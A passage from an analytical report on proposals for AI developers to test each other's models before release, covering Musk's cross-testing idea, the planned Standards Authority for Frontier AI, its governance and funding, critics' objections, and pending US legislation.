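
The public evidence does not show which account is right. A testing agreement can make a similar dispute less likely by naming the employees who may speak to the other side, the subjects they may discuss and the channel they should use. It should also let them take a concern to the arbiter without first asking a manager. Each company would promise not to punish anyone for contact that followed these rules. Staff would still need to protect trade secrets, but they would know in advance what the company considered secret.

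### Musk's proposal

The OpenAI and Anthropic agreement would have covered only models already on sale, but Musk wants rivals to test each other's models before release. In an interview with *The Economist* published in July 2026, he suggested that leading developers hold a call every few weeks and give one another a week or two of early access. The government would step in only if a company flagged a security problem that the model's developer was not trying to fix. That way, Musk said, "competitors can keep each other honest". He made a similar suggestion in September, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan.

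Musk argues that officials who do not build advanced models will struggle to judge whether one is ready for release. Competitors have that expertise, and early access would let them find problems before customers do. But giving competitors early access would require much more trust than companies have shown so far. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the Frontier Model Forum's members do not share unreleased models with one another, and that xAI is not a member.

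A short window would also favour tests for some threats over others. Automated jailbreak tests can finish in a few days if a company has enough computing power. A study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work can take months. If A fears jailbreaks and B fears biological weapons, a two-week limit gives A most of what it wants before release and B very little, although the rule is the same for both. The developers could let slow studies start on an earlier version of the model and use the final two weeks to check whether the new version behaves differently.

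The workload would be heavy too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all released new models in the month before the July interview. If each company had reviewed one new model from each of the other three, they would have had to complete 12 reviews that month. They might have to share the work, perhaps by drawing lots to choose two rivals to test each model.

Musk's plan also leaves open who decides whether a developer is really trying to fix a problem. A company that ranks the threat low could make a token fix and release the model, while its rival insisted the danger remained. Without an arbiter, the government would have to choose between their accounts at the last moment.

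### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a permanent body that could take over some of these decisions. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed the basic idea in July 2026. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a US-led organisation that would vet the most advanced models before release and slow the industry if necessary. Hassabis based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

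The US administration was considering something similar that month, an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A draft executive order then stalled. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays a report that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The companies decided to go ahead without government oversight, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a plan The Information reported on 24 September in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

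The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should keep their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. It would also write the criteria for which models need evaluation. Its planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself. Some thought the US government's testing centre lacked the resources to cover everything and wanted to supplement its tests.

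#### Who would write the rules

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dispute is over who writes the rules, who takes part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against the proposed standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

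Both critics run competing companies, but the concern is reasonable. Testing costs alone could favour large firms. If outside testing cost a hypothetical $2 million per model, that would be 0.02% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 5% for one with $40 million. According to 李, some people in the industry also worry that developers of open models, which anyone can download, would have little say in the standards. The planners did not expect to include Meta or most of those developers in the first round of evaluations, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

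A small company can release a dangerous model, so the authority should not exempt small companies altogether. It could instead scale its fees to revenue, reserve seats for companies outside the founding three, and let each of those companies nominate a protected test.

The founders could also dominate one another. Suppose each voted to include only the risks for which its own framework has a threshold. Of the six risks compared earlier, the voting rule would determine which ones entered the standard:

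| Rule for including a risk | Risks covered |
|---|---|
| All three must agree | Biological and chemical weapons; AI that speeds up AI research |
| Two of three must agree | Those two, plus hacking and AI that undermines human control |
| Any one can nominate | All six, including manipulation and nuclear and radiological weapons |

Real votes would not follow companies' thresholds so strictly, since companies also study risks for which they have no threshold. Still, a unanimity rule would produce a narrow standard that each founder already broadly met, and a majority rule would drop the two risks that only Google tracks.

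Money is another source of influence. Hassabis wrote that funding would "likely mostly come from industry", to attract good staff and pay for computing power. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The planners had not approached everyone on their list. Such people have the necessary expertise, but they would need to stand aside from decisions about organisations they work for or oversee.

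*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026) draws on banking to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The planned standards authority would fit that role if it certified auditors and published test methods. Letting it make the final decision on which dangers count would be much harder to justify, especially since *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that its enforcement powers were still unspecified.

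#### Where things stood in December

The companies had hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In early December there was no public sign of a launch, and the authority's membership, powers and role in testing remained unsettled.

The White House accord was moving faster. By 31 January 2027, each of the six signatories is due to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls and aims to convene a board committee that will review compliance, according to Stan. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber and colleagues reported, so it gives companies no legal right to test one another's models.

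Congress could require access. Three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use, while the other two bills would rely on independent verification organisations. None of these testers would be a competitor, which would avoid many of the problems with distillation and trade secrets. But the regulator or the verifiers would choose which threats to test for, so a developer with an unusual concern would have to persuade them to include it. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Developers that want a rival's tests before then will still have to negotiate a contract.
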